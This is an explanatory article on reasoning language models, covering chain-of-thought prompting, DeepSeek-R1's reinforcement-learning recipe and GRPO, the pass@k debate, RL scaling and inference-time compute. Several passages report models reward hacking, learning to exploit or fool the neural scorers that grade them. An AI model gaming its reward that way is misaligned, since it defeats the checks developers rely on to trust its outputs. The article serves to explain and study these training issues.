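# Reasoning Models and the Capability and Risk Concerns They Raised in 2025

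## What makes a language model a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before giving its final answer. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with a comparable model that anyone could download, and by late 2025 every major developer was training its general-purpose models similarly. In about a year, these models came to score far higher than their predecessors in mathematics, programming and science. This rapid improvement raised concerns about biological and cyber misuse, models that cheat or mislead, and competition between the United States and China. It also left regulators and testers with methods designed for an older kind of model.

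### Tokens, training and the cost of an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Given any text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

Developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Training slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output, after each batch of predictions. Post-training is all the training that follows. Developers may give the model good answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Training compute is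 the total computation used in all these stages, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the trained model on a task.

For most of the history of language models, training compute got nearly all the attention. An arithmetic problem from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows why inference compute matters too. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? The model wrote 27 when prompted to answer directly. When prompted to work in steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

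The network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, whether the problem is easy or hard. A model that answers at once can therefore do very little computation between reading the question and giving the number. Writing out the subtraction first gives it dozens of extra passes through the network. It also puts the 3 into the text the model reads on the next pass, so only 3 + 6 is left to compute.

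Wei and colleagues tested which of those two effects improved the answers. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many dots as the necessary equation had characters. This gave it extra computation without any written reasoning, and it did about as well as with no steps. In another variant, the model gave its answer first and its steps afterwards, which didn't help either. At least in the models of 2022, extra computation alone wasn't enough, and the steps had to have meaningful content and come before the answer.

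### From a prompt to a training method

Well before this, researchers had tried to get models to show their work. Wei and colleagues cite a 2017 project that trained a model from scratch to write out its steps and a 2021 one that adapted a pre-trained model to do so. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) also describes "scratchpads", in which models wrote down intermediate computations, mostly for problems about computer programs. Training was difficult because somebody had to write a large set of good worked solutions, which costs much more than collecting questions and answers.

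Chain-of-thought prompting got around that problem. Wei and colleagues put eight handwritten worked examples before the question, without changing the model. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, PaLM, then Google's largest model, scored 17.9% with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones. The gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, because smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense. It was tiny or negative on problems that needed only one step.

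A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples were optional. It added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, then used a second prompt to extract the final answer from what the model wrote. One of OpenAI's GPT-3 models went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier arithmetic set, though the sentence didn't help on common-sense questions. The model's parameters hadn't changed, so it must already have had the ability. Testers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance elicitation, and adding a sentence to the prompt is one of the easiest ways to do it.

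Step-by-step prompting still depended on users asking the model to work in steps. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use its chain of thought productively. During training, the model got better at catching its own mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones, and switching approach when the current one failed. Users no longer had to ask it to work in steps. On the day of release, the programmer Simon Willison described the new models as a "specialized extension" of step-by-step prompting in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024).

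That description is about right, though it can overstate the break with earlier models. Developers were already training ordinary models on step-by-step solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) acknowledges that this helped, but argues that imitation requires people to write the solutions and gives a model no way to find methods better than theirs. Reinforcement learning eases both limits because the model generates its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that work.

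### Three marks of the class

The first distinguishing feature of a reasoning model is its training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. The check can compare the model's result on a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run its code against a set of tests. DeepSeek trained its first version of R1 this way, with rewards for a correct final answer and a required layout, and no other constraint on the reasoning. OpenAI's announcement mentions reinforcement learning but doesn't describe the reward, so the DeepSeek paper is the better guide to the method.

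Reasoning models also produce much longer chains of thought than models did in 2022, though there is no agreed threshold for "long". The model's solution to the apple problem takes fewer than forty words. For o1, according to Willison, OpenAI suggested that developers allow around 25,000 tokens of reasoning on suitable prompts, or nearly 19,000 words. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary, citing competitive advantage and the wish to keep an unaltered chain for monitoring, among other reasons. It still billed developers for the hidden tokens, and Willison was "not at all happy" about it.

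The last feature of a reasoning model is that its performance improves with more inference compute. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, an exam for strong American high-school math students, against the computation the model used while answering. Accuracy rose steadily, but the computation axis was logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computation.

Each of these existed in part before o1. Chat assistants had gone through reinforcement learning for years, but mostly with a reward derived from human preferences, which measures whether people like an answer and only indirectly whether it is correct. Models wrote chains of thought when prompted, but only short ones. Extra computation at answer time could already improve accuracy in 2022. When researchers had PaLM write many worked solutions to each GSM8K problem and took the most common final answer, its score rose from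 56.9% to 74.4%, according to figures that Kojima and colleagues list. o1 combined these pieces in a single product. They also seem to be connected, since DeepSeek-AI found that its model's responses grew longer throughout training, although the model was not rewarded for length.

### From o1 to the models of late 2026

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December, along with early results from a successor, o3. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), which set off a political reaction in Washington. On 31 January OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a smaller model with three selectable levels of reasoning effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed on 24 February. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) billed it as the first "hybrid" reasoning model on the market, able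 either to answer almost at once or to reason at length first. By then, only two big model families, Mistral's and Meta's Llama, lacked an official reasoning model, according to Willison (2025) in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. OpenAI (2025) released the full o3 on 16 April and set out a plan to merge its reasoning series with its ordinary GPT series. Later that year, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers now trained all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that reasoning models had become "background infrastructure". The current leaders arrived within nine days of one another in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on the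 10th, as announced in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was out by the 17th, when Willison (2026) compared its output at several levels of reasoning effort in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

All three models reason, and none of their makers still sells reasoning as a separate product line. This makes it harder to tell which models count as reasoning models than it was in 2024, when users chose between o1 and GPT-4o.

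Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first awkward case because one model served both reasoning and non-reasoning modes. Developers could also set a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one task, at any value up to the output limit of 128,000. Since then, the choice between two modes has become a range of settings. OpenAI now documents seven settings of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists settings starting at "low", so a developer can shorten that model's reasoning but can't select "none". The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra does accept "none", according to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* shows a similar split, listing thinking as "Adaptive (always on)" for the Fable models and Opus 5.5, but just "Adaptive" for the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. "Adaptive" means that the depth and duration of the reasoning depend on the prompt,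 according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the Fable 5 release.

The effort setting can greatly change the cost of an answer. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at "high" effort and 88.71 cents at "max". Readers also need to know the effort level to interpret a benchmark score. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* specifies that its figures come from each model's highest available effort unless labeled otherwise.

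Distilled models are also hard to classify. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several small models, which then wrote long chains of thought and did well on hard problems without reinforcement learning of their own. These models have the second and third marks of a reasoning model but not the first.

It seems most sensible to define a reasoning model as one that its developer trained to produce step-by-step working. This definition includes DeepSeek's small models. It also includes a hybrid model with its reasoning switched off, although testing it that way reveals little about what it can do with reasoning on. It excludes a 2022 model that works step by step only because the prompt asks it to.

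### The dispute over the word

Some people object to calling any of this reasoning. Willison objected mildly in 2024, writing that the term has no robust definition for language models but adequately conveys what the new models are for. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), a paper about checking the code of blockchain contracts, objects more strongly. It argues that language models learn to predict the next token, so they continue learned patterns and "do not reason in the human sense".

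It is fair to describe pre-training as learning to predict the next token of text other people wrote. That description fits o1 and its successors less well, because reinforcement learning rewards them for correct answers instead. There is also some older evidence that the written steps have substance. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in correct answers and found the logic and mathematics sound in all but two. They left open what computation inside the network produces an answer, and sound written steps don't settle that question.

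The definition "a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought before its final answer" describes a kind of training and a kind of output. Outsiders can check both, at least when the developer publishes enough. A sceptic about machine reasoning can therefore use the term "reasoning model" in this sense without conceding anything about what happens inside the network.

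## How reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason

DeepSeek's R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, is the best-documented example of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September, and its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives much of the practical detail.

DeepSeek trained two models, R1-Zero and R1, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and is a base model, meaning it has gone through pre-training only. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1, the main release, went through several more stages that made its output readable and useful for ordinary requests.

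### One training step

A step starts with 32 questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes 16 answers to each, 512 in all, and they differ because the choice of each token is partly random. A checking program then scores every answer, giving 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. (The example below leaves out DeepSeek's reward for the required layout, which had equal weight.)

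How much a correct answer should count depends on how hard the question is for this particular model. The algorithm estimates that by comparing each answer with the others in its group. If the rewards in a group of $G$ answers are $r_1$ to $r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 2 answers in a group of 8 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the 2 correct answers more likely and the 6 wrong ones less likely. If only 1 of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

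If all 8 answers are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Useful questions are therefore those the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Some training recipes discard groups with identical rewards, including the one that *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

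DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns these advantages into parameter changes by maximizing the following quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i\mid q)}$$

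Here $q$ is the question, $o_i$ is the $i$-th answer, and $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the model with its current parameters $\theta$ writes that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled answers.

The ratio $\rho_i$ is an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that generated it. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 updates, and the model moved further from the older copy over the course of those updates. Clipping limits how much any one batch can change the model. If ε is 0.2, the formula stops rewarding increases in a correct answer's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops rewarding decreases in a wrong answer's probability once it falls to 0.8 times its old value.

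The formula treats a whole answer as one unit. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that computes a ratio for each token and averages over the answer. For R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose setting. It reported that a low value cut off the learning signal from many tokens and that a high value could make training unstable.

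The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen earlier copy. DeepSeek estimates the drift as

$$D_{KL}=\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-1$$

The penalty is zero when the model being trained and the reference model give the answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how much it could change overall. Khatri and colleagues omitted the penalty.

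GRPO is attractive mainly because it needs no second network. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a "value model", usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This takes memory and computation, and the prediction is hard to make when a model may reverse itself a thousand tokens later. In the Nature supplement's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. The choice of algorithm therefore seems to depend mostly on computing resources and convenience.

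### R1-Zero

Developers normally train a model to imitate good answers before they start reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped that stage to avoid the limits of human examples. It also did not use a neural network to score answers to reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit such scorers, a form of reward hacking.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, during which the model generated about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question. The average human competitor scored 37.8%. On MATH, a benchmark graded by difficulty, the model soon reached 90–95% on the easier problems, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

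Answers also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that if longer answers are correct more often, they get positive advantages more often, so training makes long answers more likely along with correct ones. In Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs on a small model, accuracy stopped improving when answer length leveled off. Long answers are rarely sampled, so the algorithm has few of them to reinforce. Penalizing repetition and short wrong answers raised average scores by 4.4% on tasks similar to the training tasks.

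The content of the reasoning changed too. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one much-discussed example, the model stops partway through an equation and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

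DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to the time when the model began using "wait" much more often. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that step, so the new limit may explain some of the sudden change. The base model's pre-training data also included plenty of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, so it probably contained examples of people and machines correcting themselves. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature paper, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that it is premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside any DeepSeek model.

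### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek fixed these problems in four stages.

To train R1, DeepSeek first collected a few thousand "cold-start" examples. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more using those as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the base model to imitate these solutions, which gave R1 its habit of thinking aloud as "I". DeepSeek warns that such vivid patterns mostly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and could lead users to trust the model too much.

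The second stage used reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it to make the output more readable.

In the third stage, the resulting model wrote many solutions to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 others on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. According to the supplement, DeepSeek then went back to the base model and trained it on this collection, so R1 was learning from an earlier model's output at this stage.

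The fourth stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. Alongside the automatic checks, DeepSeek used two reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people would find helpful and which were unsafe. It added general instruction data and preference-based rewards only for the last 400 steps, because longer training with those rewards led to reward hacking.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
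|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Cold-start examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | First reinforcement learning stage | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Training on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME. Most of the gains from the extra stages were in the other two columns. The Dev1 row shows that training on a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%.

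### Distillation

DeepSeek trained six distilled models on the same 800,000 examples, making two or three passes through the data. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. In this kind of training, the smaller model, or student, learns to predict the teacher's worked solutions token by token, as in pre-training.

Distillation takes little compute because the teacher model has already found the solutions. Under reinforcement learning, a student model has to find a correct solution before it can learn from it, which a weak model may rarely do. A distilled student is given a complete correct solution every time and can learn from each token. Wen and colleagues note that R1-Zero's method worked poorly on a 32-billion-parameter model, while distillation worked well.

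Distillation has the drawback that someone must train the teacher model first, but it combines well with reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) applied prolonged reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which improved its results by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

### New abilities or greater reliability?

Training might produce these gains by enabling a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or by making it reliably solve problems it could previously solve only sometimes. The distinction matters for forecasting because, in the second case, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

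In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance per attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

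The trained models did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, code and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that training made it more frequent but lost some rarer solutions. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model, however, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

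With hundreds of attempts, a model might also guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also held in programming, where it's nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

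Wen and colleagues doubted this conclusion and tested it with a stricter measure, which counted a problem as solved only if the answer and the reasoning were both correct. A small DeepSeek model judged each solution's reasoning several times. They got the same result as Yue and colleagues when they checked only the answers, but under the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and there was no gain on Minerva.

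They also proved a theorem about why grading only final answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, $p_c$ the share of answers with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, GRPO's average advantage is then

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for sound reasoning and}\ \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for unsound reasoning.}$$

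So training favors sound reasoning whenever α is larger than β. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if a model has learned flawed reasoning that happens to give right answers.

This reply seriously weakens the claim that base models can solve more problems. It does less to weaken the claim that the base model already contained the reasoning, since training could shift probability from unsound to sound solutions even if both were there from the start. The evidence on soundness is also uneven, because Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few dozen problems, and Wen and colleagues relied on a judge that makes mistakes.

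Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why pass@k would fall even if a model were learning new things. Suppose the model solves a training problem in 1 of 8 attempts. At that rate, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (its pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

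The same experiment did turn up new solutions. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although more problems moved the other way. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all 8 answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (GRPO as described above learns nothing from such groups. Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer −1, so presumably their version made all 8 less likely and left more room for other attempts.)

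All of these studies used base models whose pre-training data only their developers can inspect, so it's hard to say what counts as new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training tiny models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories. The models saw problems of 2 to 10 operations in pre-training, then trained with GRPO on problems of various lengths. On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but never pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models had seen, always raised pass@128 on problems of more than 10 operations, by as much as 42%. Training on problems far beyond the models' range, or well within it, didn't produce those gains.

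This seems to me the most useful result in the dispute, and it fits how the algorithm works. GRPO gets no training signal from problems the model never solves or always solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and proposes training on a graded sequence of problems. This result may also explain why prolonged training helped much more with logic puzzles than with mathematics, which pre-training had probably covered far better. However, the prolonged-training figures don't directly answer Yue and colleagues, because they don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same puzzles with more attempts.

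Later studies haven't settled the argument. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts. But after progress had apparently stopped, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored formatting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes which outputs a model produces without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally. By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on small, solvable steps lets a model build long solutions that the base model lacked.

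That last argument shows that an increase in reliability can amount to a new ability in practice. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' measure, the model may have gained no new ability, but anyone who uses it or worries about its misuse is dealing with a system that now usually completes a task it almost always failed before. Nearly all of this research used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer and modest amounts of training, so the limits it found may not apply to the largest developers' models.

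### Why mathematics and code came first

The method needs a large supply of questions with answers that a program can check quickly. Mathematics and programming have many such questions. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was difficult to determine whether they were correct.

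R1 improved most on the kinds of problems that its training could easily check. It scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, and its rating in Codeforces programming contests was 2,029, compared with 1,134. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the score rose only from 24.9% to 30.1%, since reasoning at length can't supply a fact that the model never learned. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, R1 gained about 7 points. Such bugs come with tests, but the tests take a long time to run, and DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on these tasks for that reason. One way to deal with slow checks is to let the model keep writing while other machines update its parameters. Khatri and colleagues found that a setup of this kind used computation much more efficiently.

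Developers have several ways to extend the method to tasks without a simple check. R1's training already used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. When DeepSeek selected the 800,000 examples, it also had V3 compare some answers with a reference solution, which works when the answer is known but can be phrased in many ways. Other systems score the intermediate steps as well as the result. Zhang and colleagues found that this reduced reward hacking and improved the reasoning in their artificial tasks, where they could verify every step exactly. Outside such settings, the scorer is usually another model. This takes additional computation, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out, and the model being trained may learn to fool the scorer. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) tries to train models to reason from expert demonstrations, without a checker. This makes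 more tasks available but again requires someone to produce good examples.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly in 2024 and 2025 because they had started with so little of it. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computation used for pre-training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A 27-fold increase from R1-Zero's level would match the computation used for pre-training, so tenfold increases can't continue for long without much more total computation.

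How much performance the extra computation buys was mostly guesswork until Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring it. They found that success on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A-R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $R_C$ is the rate after computation $C$. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{mid}$ is the computation needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half.

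The ceiling depends on the training method. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other popular adjustments only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner, and some methods that performed best in short runs fell behind in long ones. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover this work, a larger model matched the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

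Other research studies how to divide the available computation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings change predictably as computation grows. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends covering more problems when a run allows only a few updates, and sampling more answers per problem in longer runs. Reinforcement learning is thus becoming more predictable, as pre-training did before it, but the gains can still be small for the amount of computation used.

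Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning is very inefficient, partly because it gives the model so little information. In pre-training, a model has a correct next token to learn from at every position. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and then get a single verdict of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. (If it succeeds a quarter of the time, as in the example of 8 answers, the verdict carries 0.81 bits on average.) Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which sets out this argument, estimates that a model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pre-training.

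In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) examines OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models and finds that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from enabling models to make good use of longer chains of thought, with a smaller improvement at any fixed length. Ord calculates that developers typically need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Each jump between generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute, and Ord estimates that a similar jump would take roughly 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord therefore expects progress to slow and more of the cost to fall on each use of a model.

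The information argument explains these diminishing returns less well than it seems to. A fixed handicap, however large, multiplies the compute needed for every gain by the same factor, so later gains would get progressively harder only if the handicap grew during training. It probably does grow somewhat, as answers get longer and each verdict covers more tokens, but it's unclear whether this is enough to account for Ord's figures.

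Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks AI trends, objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Both points seem right to me. The 10,000-to-100 ratio rests on a few charts from one company, and the work by Khatri and colleagues suggests that a better recipe or a larger base model can raise the performance ceiling. Ord's forecast also assumed that the growth of pre-training had stalled, which is a separate question. The ratio is a reasonable warning about repeating the step from o1 to o3 with the same methods, but a much less reliable guide to the limits of reinforcement learning.

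## How more computation at answer time improves answers, and where it stops helping

A trained model often gives better answers when it does more computation on each question, even though its parameters stay the same. It can use the extra computation serially, by writing one longer chain of thought in which later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them. It can also answer the same question many times in parallel, with the final answer picked by voting, ranking or checking. Many systems do both.

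In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord compared pre-training to an employee's schooling and inference compute to time on the job. A model that answers at once is like someone dictating a client's report with no second draft. Giving that person 1,000 minutes instead of 10 should produce a better report, but the client pays for the extra time on every report. Ord estimated that a developer who uses inference compute in place of a tenfold increase in pre-training pays about ten times as much each time the model runs.

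### Many attempts at one question

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula given earlier. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the model succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. It takes 22 attempts to reach 90% and 44 to reach 99%.

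Scores on a whole benchmark rise more slowly than this, because p varies between problems. If a model solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half never, its single-attempt score is also 10%. With ten attempts it solves only 45% of the set, and it can't exceed 50% with any number of attempts.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts per problem to see how far this goes. They measured pass@k, which they call coverage. To get a stable figure, they generated N attempts at a problem, counted the C correct ones, and calculated how often a random selection of k would include a correct one:

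$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If 1 of 10 attempts is correct, a random selection of 5 includes it half the time. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. The older Pythia models solved none of them even with 10,000, probably because they were trained on less code.

### Recognising the right answer

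A 65% chance of getting at least one right answer in ten helps only if somebody can identify it. Picking one of the ten at random brings the success rate back to 10%.

Programs can check answers for some tasks, for example by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, Brown and colleagues raised a DeepSeek model's success rate from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. These figures rely on the benchmark's own tests to identify a working fix, and a programmer facing a new bug may not have such tests.

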